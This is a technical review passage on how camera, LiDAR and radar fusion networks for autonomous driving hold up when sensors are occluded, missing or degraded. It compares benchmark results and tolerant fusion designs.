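Dirt and spray often reach several sensors at once. In MSC-Bench, Liu and colleagues combined two camera faults (missing cameras and lost frames) with three LiDAR faults. They found that missing LiDAR beams harmed object detectors most, both alone and combined with either camera fault. They also report substantial harm when camera faults coincide with incomplete echoes.

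The effect also varied by network. CMT did better than BEVFusion under all 16 degradations and had the best result under 12 of them, while DeepInteraction did worse than BEVFusion under eight.

Hao and colleagues give clearer numbers for the map network MapTR. The table shows the share of its clean mAP that it kept, averaged over three severity levels:

| LiDAR fault | Cameras working | Cameras missing | Camera frames lost |
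|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Fewer beams | 98.5% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Interference from another LiDAR | 85.0% | 58.1% | 54.3% |

Missing cameras lower performance by 21.3 percentage points and interference lowers it by 15.0. Together they lower it by 41.9 points, more than the 36.3 obtained by adding the separate losses. Lost frames show the same pattern, but having fewer LiDAR beams adds almost nothing to the loss from missing cameras.

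A possible reason is that interference creates false points, which the network can reject more easily when images show that nothing is there, whereas missing beams create no false objects to reject. The row for fewer beams should be treated with caution, however, because it conflicts with the much lower MSC-Bench figure mentioned earlier. Neither benchmark includes dirt on both sensors, so the extra damage from combined faults is a reason to test that case but does not provide an estimate of its effect.

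### How the fusion strategy affects robustness

In MultiCorrupt, Beemelmanns and colleagues compared five detectors that combine sensor data in different ways. These are the shares of clean NDS that each one kept, averaged over three severity levels:

| Detector | Missing cameras | Random points removed | LiDAR beams removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 97.4% | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| SparseFusion | 95.4% | 87.9% | 68.9% |
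| BEVFusion | 97.4% | 87.2% | 67.6% |
| TransFusion | 98.5% | 85.1% | 63.3% |
| DeepInteraction | 84.2% | 88.2% | 65.5% |

The two LiDAR tests again show that the pattern of data loss matters, this time with the same detectors and within one study. Random dropout removed 80% of the points on average, and beam removal removed about 71% of the beams. Yet every detector's performance fell at least twice as much under beam removal.

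Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the differences between the detectors to their designs. TransFusion, whose object queries depend on the LiDAR, performs best of the five when cameras are missing and worst under both LiDAR faults. In DeepInteraction, camera and LiDAR features influence each other early and with equal weight, so a fault in either can spread to the other. DeepInteraction is the only detector to lose more than 5% when cameras are missing. CMT also gives the sensors equal weight, but it keeps their features separate until the queries collect them, and its training included missing sensors.

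These explanations fit the scores, but the detectors differ in other ways. CMT, for example, uses images of 1600 × 640 pixels, compared with 704 × 256 for BEVFusion. Only a test that changed one part of a network at a time could show which difference matters.

Later tests give less support to the explanation for SparseFusion. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute its robustness to parallel branches that detect objects almost independently for each sensor. If the branches were independent, the camera branch should keep working without LiDAR. But Zhang and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.0% for SparseFusion with no LiDAR points, and Dong and colleagues found that removing a 90-degree sector of the LiDAR data reduced its mAP from 70.5% to 32.4%, a much larger drop than for the other five networks they tested. Separate branches evidently do not guarantee that a network can still detect objects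 with only one sensor.

### Results from 2026 on newer detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested a wide range of detectors under the same faults. Seven fusion networks with no special preparation for sensor loss, including BEVFusion, TransFusion and SparseFusion, scored between 0.0% and 0.1% mAP without LiDAR. They scored 20% to 24% with LiDAR limited to a 120-degree view and 56% to 62% without cameras. SparseFusion scored zero without LiDAR even though it had the highest score of the seven on clean data.

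Networks prepared for missing sensors do much better, as these mAP scores show:

| Detector | Clean | No LiDAR | LiDAR limited to 120° | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 56.2 |
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 57.8 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 41.7 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 48.6 | 61.4 |

CMT and MoME still detect objects outside the LiDAR's field of view. If MoME used both sensors inside the 120-degree view and only cameras outside it, its expected score would be one third of 70.3 plus two thirds of 40.6, or 50.5. Its actual score is 48.6. The same calculation gives 48.4 for CMT, which scores 41.7. MoME may come closer to its expected score because it chooses which sensors to use for each object, and when the LiDAR's view is limited, a single frame contains some objects that need the cameras and others that do not.

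Losing the LiDAR still degrades these networks' performance more than losing the cameras. The detector in *MambaFusion*, which was also trained with missing sensors, keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR.

SARFusion, a detector from September 2026, also chooses between camera, LiDAR and fused features for each object. Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) report in *SARFusion* that it sends most queries to the camera branch when the LiDAR fails and most to the LiDAR branch when the cameras fail. This shows that the network changes its choices as intended. However, they report accuracy only for clean data, snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, so the paper doesn't show how many objects the detector finds with an occluded sensor.

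### The argument that fusion depends on LiDAR

Kumar and colleagues conclude from their results that BEVFusion relies more on LiDAR than on cameras for object detection. Their reasoning can be set out in four premises:

1. Removing 90% of the LiDAR points lowers the fused mAP by 18.4 points.
2. Soiling the cameras lowers it by 2.8 points.
3. The two occlusions are equally severe.
4. If equally severe occlusions cause unequal losses, the network relies more on the sensor whose occlusion costs more.

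The first two premises are measurements, but the third is an assumption. The paper describes the camera occlusion as moderate and the LiDAR occlusion as heavy, which counts against that assumption. Milder dropout reverses the result. Removing 30% of the LiDAR points lowers mAP by only 1.3 points, less than soiling the cameras does. By interpolation, the two occlusions lower mAP equally when the LiDAR loses about 44% of its points.

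One way to compare camera soiling with LiDAR dropout is to match the percentage of mAP that each removes from a single-sensor version. As calculated earlier, this pairs the soiling with about 87% dropout, which lowers the fused score by about 16 points. Matching the loss in points instead gives about 77% dropout and a fused loss of about 8 points. With either method, LiDAR occlusion lowers the fused score at least three times as much as soiling does, so the conclusion still holds, although the size of the difference depends on the method.

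Completely removing one sensor at a time avoids the problem of matching the severity of camera and LiDAR occlusion. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion scores 0.0% without LiDAR and 56.2% without cameras. All seven fusion networks that were unprepared for a missing sensor score lower without LiDAR than without cameras, which is the best evidence that they depend more on LiDAR.

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, removing 60% of the LiDAR points reduced the LiDAR-only version's mAP by 12%, while soiling reduced the camera-only version's mAP by 41%. These results do not support their argument that LiDAR is more sensitive to occlusion because its spatial structure collapses when many points are lost, whereas partly covered images usually keep enough context.

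The fourth premise is also too simple, because it treats two kinds of reliance as one. A network may lose accuracy because the missing sensor was the more informative one, which no design can fully prevent, or because it fails to use the sensor it still has, which is a fault in the design or training. Scores from single-sensor versions help separate the two. A fused network that switched perfectly to its cameras would score about 35.6% without LiDAR. BEVFusion therefore scores zero mostly because it fails to use its cameras, whereas CMT's 37.8% reflects the limits of camera-based detection.

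The same test shows a smaller dependence on cameras. The LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion reaches 64.7%, but the fused network without images reaches only 56% to 63% in the four studies that tested it. With soiled cameras, BEVFusion reaches 65.7% in Kumar and colleagues' study, so testing only with soiled cameras would not have shown this weakness.

The conclusion applies to object detection but not to every task. In these tests, missing cameras harm road mapping more than fewer LiDAR beams do. MapTR scores 62.5% mAP with both sensors. With missing cameras, it retains 78.7% of its two-sensor score, or about 49% mAP, which is below the 55.6% it scores with LiDAR alone, so it fails the single-sensor criterion. With fewer LiDAR beams, it still scores about 61.5%, well above the 50.3% it scores with cameras alone.

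## Camera and radar fusion when one sensor is occluded

Radar costs far less than LiDAR, so some designers combine it with cameras and omit LiDAR. This makes the cameras more important, because radar's sparse points give little information about the shape of objects or the layout of the road. A dirty lens should therefore harm a camera-radar network more than a camera-LiDAR one, unless the network has learned to rely more on radar when the camera image is poor.

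### Adding LiDAR and radar to occluded cameras

The University of Limerick group that created Occluded nuScenes ran an early test in the first weeks of 2025. The researchers occluded the nuScenes camera images, projected them into a bird's-eye view and measured how accurately a network marked the cells that vehicles occupy. They then added LiDAR and radar data to recover the lost accuracy. For the same task, Kumar and colleagues later reported that occlusion lowered Simple-BEV's vehicle IoU from 47.4 to 34.3.

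The loss for Simple-BEV in Occluded nuScenes probably describes cameras alone. *BEVCar* lists a clean score of 47.4 for Simple-BEV with cameras only and 55.7 with cameras and radar. The Occluded nuScenes result is therefore a baseline for fusion tests and doesn't show that fusion fails.

Extra sensors raise the score even when every camera is clean, so recovering 13 points would not prove that fusion compensates for a dirty lens. Mustajbasic, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SMAB*, trained Simple-BEV with cameras, radar and LiDAR and measured an IoU of 64.9, which is 17.5 points above the camera-only version. A three-sensor network could therefore lose 13 points to dirty lenses and still beat clean cameras alone. Testing the same three-sensor network with clean and dirty cameras is more informative, because it shows how much the dirt lowers the score. Comparing the dirty-camera result with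 that of a network that uses only LiDAR and radar shows whether the dirty images still help.

### BEVCar, MMTraP and CVT with occluded cameras

The group's second study, *Exploring Sensor Impact and Architectural Robustness in Adverse Weather on BEV Perception*, appeared in the *IEEE Open Journal of Vehicular Technology* later in 2025. It occludes cameras, radar and LiDAR and compares several networks that segment vehicles and the road. Its main figures are for three networks with occluded cameras.

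The Cross-View Transformer (CVT) uses only cameras, while MMTraP uses cameras, radar and LiDAR. Sharma, Das and colleagues (2025) designed *MMTraP* to predict the paths of other vehicles, and some of them also worked on the occlusion study.

BEVCar combines cameras and radar in four steps:

1. An image network called DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed during training, extracts features from the camera images. A separate encoder computes features from each radar point's position, velocity and reflection strength.
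2. BEVCar copies the camera features along their rays, which gives no information about distance, and then uses the radar points to filter this first version of the grid.
3. Attention layers refine the grid by sampling the images again.
4. Queries that contain the radar features gather camera features from the refined grid.

The table compares the three networks' scores under camera occlusion with clean scores from the *BEVCar* paper and from Sharma and colleagues.

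| Network | Sensors | Vehicle IoU, clean | Vehicle IoU, occluded | mIoU, clean | mIoU, occluded | mIoU retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVCar | Camera, radar | 58.4 | 45.6 | 70.9 | 53.6 | 76% |
| MMTraP | Camera, LiDAR, radar | 63.2 | 37.9 | 64.6 | 47.9 | 74% |
| CVT | Camera | 36.0 | 36.0 | 55.2 | 46.6 | 84% |

BEVCar scores highest under occlusion but is not necessarily the most robust, because CVT keeps a larger share of its clean-data score. BEVCar's lead over CVT in mIoU shrinks from 15.7 points on clean data to 7.0 under occlusion. These retention figures are approximate, because the Limerick group may have used different versions of the networks or averaged over different classes. The *BEVCar* paper averages mIoU over only two classes, vehicles and drivable road.

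CVT's vehicle score is also suspicious. A camera-only network should detect fewer vehicles through dirty lenses, yet its IoU is 36.0 in both the clean and occluded columns, while its mIoU falls by almost 9 points. The group may have retrained CVT to a higher clean score or mistakenly entered the clean figure in the occluded column. In the second case, BEVCar's true lead for vehicles would be larger than 9.6 points.

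With all its sensors in use, MMTraP lost 40% of its vehicle IoU under camera occlusion, even though its LiDAR and radar still worked. Having more kinds of sensor evidently did not protect it.

### Whether transformers and backward projection are more robust

The second study concludes that transformer-based networks, which fuse data through attention layers, are consistently more robust than geometry-based ones, and that backward projection "seems to offer greater resilience" than forward projection. Paired statistical tests gave p < 0.001 for BEVCar's lead over the other networks. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests do not show which part of BEVCar is responsible.

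CVT is itself a transformer and has the lowest scores of the three, so comparing BEVCar with CVT can't support the claim about transformers. BEVCar also has radar, which CVT lacks. On clean data, adding radar raises BEVCar's vehicle IoU from 48.8 to 58.4. This 9.6-point gain equals BEVCar's lead over CVT under occlusion, so radar alone could account for the lead, although its contribution may change when the lenses are dirty.

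The image network seems less important. Replacing DINOv2 with the older ResNet-101 lowers BEVCar's vehicle IoU on clean images by only 1.1 points. However, DINOv2 might cope better with dirt or blur, and a test on clean images would not show this.

A comparison with Simple-BEV, which fuses by joining the features, also gives little support to the claim about transformers. Simple-BEV, using cameras alone, lost 13.1 points of vehicle IoU (a relative drop of 28%), while BEVCar, using cameras and radar, lost 12.8 points (22%). The results come from different papers, which may have used different occlusions, but they make a large benefit from attention unlikely.

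Darkness provides another test in which the cameras deteriorate and the radar does not. The *BEVCar* paper gives these vehicle IoU scores for the daytime and night-time scenes in the nuScenes validation set:

| Network | Sensors | Fusion | Day | Night | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVCar without radar | Camera | None | 48.7 | 42.1 | 86% |
| Simple-BEV | Camera, radar | Joined features | 55.5 | 54.0 | 97% |
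| BEVCar | Camera, radar | Attention | 58.3 | 57.4 | 98% |

Adding radar raised retention by about 12 percentage points, while the choice between attention and joined features changed it by about one. Although night scenes contain different traffic and darkness degrades an image differently from dirt, the results suggest that radar matters much more than the fusion method. Radar did not help retention on the map, where BEVCar's mIoU over all map classes fell from 57.3 by day to 42.4 at night, about the same relative loss as without radar.

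The claim about projection is plausible. Dirt can distort the depths that forward projection predicts and so send features to the wrong cells, but it does not alter the calibration that backward projection relies on. However, BEVCar does not use backward projection alone, because its second step projects image features outwards along their rays before the attention layers take features from the images.

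Projection and attention are also separate design choices. *GaussianCaR* (2026) classes both simple interpolation and attention as backward projection, so a network can project backwards without being a transformer. Four existing camera-radar networks combine the choices in different ways:

| Network | Projection | Fusion | Clean vehicle IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-BEV | Backward | Joined features | 55.7 |
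| BEVCar | Mainly backward | Attention | 58.4 |
| CaR1 | Forward, as in BEVFusion | Adaptive weighting | 57.6 |
| CRN (Camera Radar Net) | Forward | Attention | 58.8 |

The score for CaR1, a network built on BEVFusion, comes from *CaR1* (Montiel-Marín, Llamazares and colleagues, 2025). CRN used LiDAR during training to learn depth. All four networks score within about three points of one another on clean data, so a comparison of their scores under the same occlusion would be easier to interpret than one between BEVCar and CVT. A stricter test would change one part of a single network, such as the projection, and keep its sensors, image network and training the same.

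### Blurring the front camera

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* covers five camera-radar networks. CRN and RADIANT detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each point in the image. The researchers present their changes to the data as attacks but also describe ordinary blur as imitating dust or dirt on the lens, so their results can serve as degradation tests.

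They altered only the front camera and left the other five cameras and all the radar data clean. The table shows the detectors' mAP at the weakest and strongest settings:

| Change to the front camera | CRN, weakest | CRN, strongest | RADIANT, weakest | RADIANT, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 47.3 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 44.2 | 35.3 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Median blur | 41.1 | 35.3 | 29.1 | 27.1 |
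| Bilateral blur | 44.4 | 37.3 | 33.8 | 28.5 |
| Vertical motion blur | 40.7 | 35.4 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 40.6 | 35.3 | 31.0 | 27.1 |
| Radial blur | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
| Rotational blur | 37.6 | 35.8 | 27.9 | 27.1 |
| Extra lens | 43.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 27.0 |

With six of the eight changes, CRN ends up between 35.3% and 35.8%, and more blur then makes no difference. For example, median blur gives 35.3% with a kernel either 45 or 75 pixels wide. RADIANT levels off at about 27%. At full strength, bilateral blur, which preserves strong edges, has the least effect on both networks.

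The likely explanation is that the front camera contributes nothing by this stage and the remaining score comes from the other five directions. The researchers did not test a missing front camera, but replacing the front image with a black one would check this. CRN and RADIANT both level off at 75% of their clean mAP despite their different designs, which gives the explanation some support. If both had lost every object in front of the car, the share of mAP each keeps would depend mainly on how much of the traffic is there, which is the same for both.

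If this is right, the system missed objects in front of the car even though the radar was clean. The overall scores would then understate the danger, because a 25% loss could include nearly every object in the direction of travel.

### Removing radar points

The same study removed up to 70% of the radar points, added false "ghost" points or changed the measured distances, while all the cameras stayed clean. These are the resulting mAP scores:

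| Change to the radar data | CRN | RADIANT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 38.0 |
| 30% of points removed | 57.2 | 37.5 |
| 50% of points removed | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| 70% of points removed | 55.9 | 37.0 |
| 10% ghost points added | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| 50% ghost points added | 53.7 | 37.2 |
| Distances wrong by 200% | 53.0 | 36.5 |

Removing 70% of the radar points lowered mAP by 1.6 points for CRN and 1.0 for RADIANT. These losses are small even compared with the scatter in the results, since adding 10% ghost points appeared to improve both networks by 0.6 or 0.7 points. CRN's average position error grew by only 1 cm, from 41.6 to 42.6 cm, although measuring distance is one of radar's main strengths.

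The camera and radar tests have different baselines. CRN's clean mAP is 47.3% in the camera tests and 57.5% in the radar tests, and RADIANT's is 36.3% and 38.0%. The study does not explain the difference, which could come from different versions of the networks or different data. Subtracting a score in one table from a score in the other is therefore meaningless. Relative losses are safer to compare, but these may also change with the version of the network.

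Cam&mmWave avoids this problem because its clean error is the same in both sets of tests, so for this network at least, the difference between camera and radar faults is real. The strongest Gaussian blur raised its mean depth error from 2.04 to 10.53, about five times the original. Removing 70% of the radar points raised it from 2.04 to 2.09, less than 3%.

However, the camera fault is more severe than the radar fault. Heavy blur seems to disable the front camera, whereas the radar test leaves 30% of the points. If the removal is random, a car with ten radar returns loses all of them in less than 3% of cases (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A covered front radar would lose its whole view ahead. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore be due to the mild radar test.

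### What small radar losses mean

If removing the radar completely also did little harm, the network might be robust to radar failure because its cameras supply the missing information, or it might barely use radar at all. Either kind of network would do well in a car with a failed radar and clean lenses, but only the first could also rely on radar when the lenses are dirty.

The study calls the detectors comparatively robust, but its explanation supports the second reading. In these detectors, the object proposals usually come from the camera. The network then keeps only the radar points that match a proposal and gives less weight to those it rates as unreliable. This filtering removes many false radar points, but it also discards correct ones when the camera has missed the object, which is when the car most needs the radar.

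The test that separates the two readings is to remove the radar while the cameras are occluded. Consider two imaginary detectors that both score 50 with clean sensors and 49 without radar:

| Detector | Cameras occluded, radar working | Cameras occluded, no radar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 25 |
| B | 30 | 29 |

Radar contributes 15 points to detector A when its cameras are occluded, so A uses radar as a backup. Radar contributes one point to detector B, which hardly uses it in either condition. BEVFusion similarly uses its cameras as a backup for LiDAR, since they add far more when most of the LiDAR points are missing.

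An informative test would occlude a camera and a radar that face the same way and score only the objects in that direction. Otherwise the five clean cameras would hide most of the effect. The radar must also return no points, since even a few on each car may be enough to detect it.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* does not test this combination, because it alters one kind of sensor at a time. But its blur results suggest that CRN and RADIANT behave like detector B in front of the car, where working radar seems to have preserved few or no detections. CRN does make some use of radar, since wrong distances lowered its mAP by 4.5 points. It seems to use radar to adjust objects that the cameras have already found.

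BEVCar looks more like detector A. By day, the version with radar scores 9.6 points higher in vehicle IoU than the version without it, and at night the gap widens to 15.3. The two versions were trained separately, though, and a network trained with radar may do worse than a camera-only one when the radar fails. The two depth networks in *Selection, Not Fusion* also differed sharply in how much performance they lost without radar. The dispute therefore has no single answer for camera-radar fusion, and each network needs to be tested.

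These results all come from the sparse radars in nuScenes and may not hold for other radars. A network may rely more on a denser 4D radar, so losing it could reduce performance more.

### Tests with three kinds of sensor

Radar adds much less to the score when the car also has LiDAR. Mustajbasic and colleagues built SMAB, a network that merges camera, radar and LiDAR features through attention. Adding radar to cameras and LiDAR raises its vehicle IoU from 63.4 to 64.9, a gain of 1.5 points. In Simple-BEV without LiDAR, adding radar to the cameras gains 8.3 points. Both radar and LiDAR measure distance, so each adds less when the other is working.

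The group then dropped one kind of sensor at random during testing. SMAB had already been trained on examples with one camera or a whole kind of sensor missing.

| Signal that drops out | IoU at a 5% drop rate | IoU at a 10% drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| Radar | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| LiDAR | 63.9 | 63.4 |
| Cameras | 61.8 | 59.7 |

SMAB seems to find almost no vehicles when its cameras are missing, even though the LiDAR and radar still work. Mustajbasic and colleagues describe the losses in IoU as relatively minor, but the scores average over all the data, and at least 90% of each signal was intact. If the cameras dropped out in 10% of the frames and the network found no vehicles in those frames, the IoU would fall by slightly less than 10%, to about 59. At a drop rate of 5%, it would fall to about 62. The measured scores, 59.7 and 61.8, are close to these estimates. The calculation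 assumes that all six cameras drop out together. If they drop out one at a time, the same conclusion applies to the part of the surroundings that each camera covers.

The same reasoning gives a much higher estimate when LiDAR is missing. The drop from 64.9 to 63.4 implies an IoU of roughly 50 in the affected frames, not far below the 55.1 of a SMAB network trained with only cameras and radar. The estimate for missing radar is about 60.

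SMAB thus depends most on its cameras, and BEVFusion on its LiDAR. The task may explain part of this difference, since SMAB marks vehicles on a grid and BEVFusion detects boxes. SMAB's LiDAR input is also much sparser, because it uses only the current sweep, while nuScenes detectors commonly merge ten. Which sensor's occlusion matters most therefore depends on the network and task.

Mustajbasic and colleagues dropped only one kind of sensor at a time, so the small losses in their table when radar is missing can be interpreted in the same two ways as those of CRN and RADIANT. Occluding the cameras alone would not settle which interpretation is right, because a working LiDAR can still supply the distances that a missing radar would have measured. To find out whether radar is a real backup, researchers would have to occlude the cameras and the LiDAR together, as spray from a lorry might, and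 compare the scores with and without radar.

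## Fusion designs that tolerate missing and degraded sensors

BEVFusion scores 50% mAP after losing 90% of its LiDAR points at random, but almost zero after losing all of them. Engineers aim instead for graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually as a fault gets worse and does not collapse while useful data remain. At a minimum, a fusion network should meet the single-sensor criterion, which is to match a network that uses only the working sensor. A tolerant design may also lower accuracy on clean data, which would affect every drive, including the many on which no sensor fails.

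### Training on degraded data

The most direct method is to include faulty data in the training set. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* describes a test of this on MVX-Net, a network that attaches image features to LiDAR points. Yu and colleagues found that degrading all of the training data considerably reduced accuracy on clean data. They therefore drew a random number for each sample to decide whether to degrade it, and then picked one fault from the same toolkit that generates the nuScenes-R test data. The mAP scores show a mixed result:

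| nuScenes data | Original MVX-Net | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61.0 | 59.4 |
| Camera faults | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| LiDAR faults | 26.4 | 24.6 |

Fine-tuning made the network more tolerant of camera faults but less tolerant of LiDAR faults. MVX-Net cannot attach image features where there are no LiDAR points, and training cannot change that. The drop of 1.8 points may mean that the network learned to rely less on images and therefore even more on LiDAR.

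On the Waymo data, the reported average over all faults rises from 44.3 to 47.7 after fine-tuning, but the two averages do not seem to cover the same faults. The first average matches the separate camera and LiDAR results only if it includes three LiDAR faults, and the second only if it includes two. If both included three, the fine-tuned network would average about 44.8, a gain of half a point.

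### Hiding a whole sensor during training

Sensor dropout hides all the data from one sensor in randomly chosen training samples, so the network has to find the objects with the other sensor. *MambaFusion* trains its detector this way, with a dropout probability of 15%. The detector keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras (about 64% mAP) and 67.3% without LiDAR (about 50% mAP).

These scores are high, but the paper gives no results for the same network trained without dropout, so it is unclear how much of the tolerance comes from dropout or whether dropout lowers the clean score of 74.9%.

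Another possible source of tolerance is the way the network weights the two sensors in each cell of its ground grid:

fused = (g × C/σ_C² + (1 − g) × L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

C and L are the camera and LiDAR features. A small network computes the weight g, between 0 and 1, from cues such as the density of LiDAR points and the agreement between cameras. The variances σ_C² and σ_L² are the network's estimates of the uncertainty in each sensor's features. If g is 0.5 and the camera's variance is four times the LiDAR's, the camera gets 20% of the weight and the LiDAR 80%. This weighting protects against a dirty lens only if the dirt raises the camera's estimated variance or lowers g. Otherwise, the muddy image keeps its weight even when the features extracted from it are wrong.

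### Separate experts for each combination of sensors

MoME, the network by Park and colleagues that chooses sensors for each object query, contains three decoders, which are the layers that turn queries into boxes. One uses camera features, one uses LiDAR features, and one uses both. The training and use of these "experts" work as follows:

1. All three decoders learn to detect objects from clean data.
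2. The researchers freeze the decoders, meaning that their weights no longer change. They then hide the cameras in a third of the samples and the LiDAR in another third, and train a router to choose the decoder that matches the remaining data.
3. In use, the router examines the camera and LiDAR features in a small window around each query's position and sends the query to one decoder.

The window lets the router select the camera decoder for a car on the LiDAR's blocked side and the combined decoder for a car on the other side.

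A simpler design would run all three decoders and keep the most confident result. Park and colleagues reject it because it triples the decoding work and the decoders' confidence scores are not on a common scale. For example, the camera decoder might give a badly placed box a confidence of 0.7 while the LiDAR decoder gives an accurate box 0.6, and the system would keep the worse one.

The following mAP scores compare MoME with CMT, which also hides sensors during training but has a single decoder. The MoME scores come from a rerun by Thai and colleagues.

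| Fault | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| No LiDAR points | 38.3 | 42.4 |
| LiDAR limited to 120° | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| Only 4 LiDAR beams left | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| All cameras black | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Mud on the lenses | 65.0 | 64.1 |

MoME is not visibly less accurate than CMT on clean data, and it scores 1.5 to 4.3 points higher when a sensor provides no data, or none from some directions. Its experts do not help when the LiDAR is sparse or the lenses are muddy, which is consistent with a router trained only on examples of complete loss.

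### Adding a module to an existing detector

Retraining a whole detector takes a lot of computation, so some researchers add a module to one that already works. In SB-BEVFusion, Essl and colleagues replace the step that joins BEVFusion's camera and LiDAR feature maps. The new module averages the maps when both sensors deliver data and passes on the available map unchanged when only one does. The same encoder and detection head process the result in every case. They train on each sample three times, once with both sensors, once with LiDAR only and once with cameras only, while each sensor's feature extractor stays frozen.

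| Available data | BEVFusion mAP | SB-BEVFusion mAP | UniBEV mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| LiDAR only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

Without cameras, SB-BEVFusion nearly matches the 64.7% scored by BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version. Without LiDAR, it improves greatly on BEVFusion but remains far below the 35.6% scored by the camera-only version, so it fails the single-sensor criterion. UniBEV, a network designed for missing sensors, is much more accurate than SB-BEVFusion with cameras alone but less accurate with both sensors. On clean data, SB-BEVFusion raises mAP by 0.5 points and lowers NDS by 0.6.

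The module helps much less with degraded data. It raises the average NDS from 52.7 to 53.2 across five kinds of degradation from MultiCorrupt at three strengths. The average hardly changes when the LiDAR has fewer beams.

*ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) leaves the whole detector frozen and replaces missing features with a prediction. Its module stores each sensor's features from the past six frames. When a sensor delivers nothing, the module estimates how the features have changed since the last frame and adds this change to the stored features. It also estimates how uncertain the prediction is at each position, and gives uncertain positions less weight when it uses one sensor's features to correct the other's. When both sensors work, the detector uses their features directly, so its accuracy should stay the same.

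In the tests, each of the two sensors drops out independently with a given probability. When that probability is 30%, both are missing in 9% of frames, a case that most other designs do not cover.

| Drop rate | BEVFusion mAP | With ModalPatch | CMT mAP | With ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60.7 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 68.0 |
| 30% | 43.3 | 50.6 | 42.9 | 58.8 |
| 50% | 27.7 | 31.4 | 27.2 | 44.2 |

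A weak baseline probably inflates the gains for CMT. At a 30% drop rate, both sensors work in 49% of frames and each works alone in 21%. Weighting Park and colleagues' scores for each case by these shares gives about 46% mAP for BEVFusion, 51% for UniBEV and 55% for CMT. Li and colleagues measured 43%, 49% and 43%. The estimates are 2 or 3 points too high for BEVFusion and UniBEV but 12 too high for CMT. Li and colleagues may have used a version of CMT that had not learned to work without LiDAR.

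Independent dropout also suits a module that relies on memory, because long gaps are rare. At a drop rate of 30%, the chance that a sensor is missing from six frames in a row is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. But mud on a LiDAR cover can stay for hours, and after six frames the memory would contain only the module's own predictions. The module also can't predict a pedestrian who steps into the road after the sensor has failed, unless the other sensor detects them.

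### Repairing features before fusion

Thai and colleagues designed Boundary Feature Repair for sensors that still deliver data. They too keep the detector frozen, but they correct the current features just before the detector fuses them. For the camera, the correction is:

C′ = C + γ × R(C)

C is the original feature map, R is a small network that computes a correction, and γ sets the strength of that correction in each channel. All values of γ start at zero, so the detector initially behaves as it did without the correction. During training, the software degrades some of the input and adjusts R and γ to improve the final detections. A similar module for LiDAR computes several alternative feature maps and adds a weighted mix of their differences from the original.

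On KITTI-C, the two modules together raised the average precision of Focals Conv-F on degraded data from 73.7% to 77.0%, with almost no change on clean data (85.9% to 86.0%). In simulated snow, average precision rose from 34.6% to 54.7%. The modules added 3.5 milliseconds to a processing time of 43.5 milliseconds.

On nuScenes, the gains were smaller for MoME, which already tolerates missing sensors. With the LiDAR limited to 120 degrees, mAP rose from 48.2% to 50.5%, and with mud on the lenses, it rose from 64.1% to 64.6%. With no LiDAR points, mAP fell from 42.4% to 42.1%, as expected, because the method needs some data to repair. Clean mAP fell by 0.5 points. Average retention over six faults rose from 80.1% to 81.4%, but about half of that increase comes from dividing by the lower clean score.

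### Separating shared from sensor-specific features

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, start from the observation that cameras and LiDAR record some of the same facts, such as an object's class, position and size. If dirt hides these facts from one sensor, the other may still supply them. Their network, based on BEVFusion, first splits each sensor's features into a shared part and a specific part. Three rules guide the split during training:

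- The shared features from the camera and the LiDAR should be as similar as possible.
- The shared and specific features of each sensor should overlap as little as possible.
- A temporary detection head must be able to find objects from the shared features alone.

The temporary head is necessary because, without it, the network could satisfy the other two rules by setting all the shared features to zero. Removing the head lowered clean mAP from 68.5% to 67.6% and average retention from 77.4% to 74.2%.

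The network then recombines the parts in three experts, for the camera, the LiDAR and both. It sums all three experts' outputs, using weights that depend on the data, whereas MoME sends each query to one expert. The complete network raised clean mAP to 69.5% and average retention to 81.7%, although Ding and colleagues trained it only on clean data. With heavy fog affecting both sensors, it scored 63.9%, compared with 58.9% for BEVFusion.

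It performs poorly when the LiDAR has a narrow field of view. With 120 degrees left, it scored 29.6%, better than BEVFusion's 22.0% but worse than BEVFusion's camera-only version.

### Why an absent sensor is easier to handle

A car could handle an absent sensor by storing three ordinary networks, BEVFusion and its LiDAR-only and camera-only versions, and running whichever matches the available sensors. This would meet the single-sensor criterion with no loss of clean accuracy, but the car would need more memory and would have to know which sensors are delivering data.

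When a sensor still sends data but the data are corrupted, the system has to detect the fault, locate it, and estimate how much of the data is still usable. Several of the designs above skip this step. SB-BEVFusion ignores an unplugged camera, but if mud covers the lens, the camera's features still make up half of the average. ModalPatch predicts features only when data are missing, so it would pass features from a mud-covered camera to the detector and store them for later predictions.

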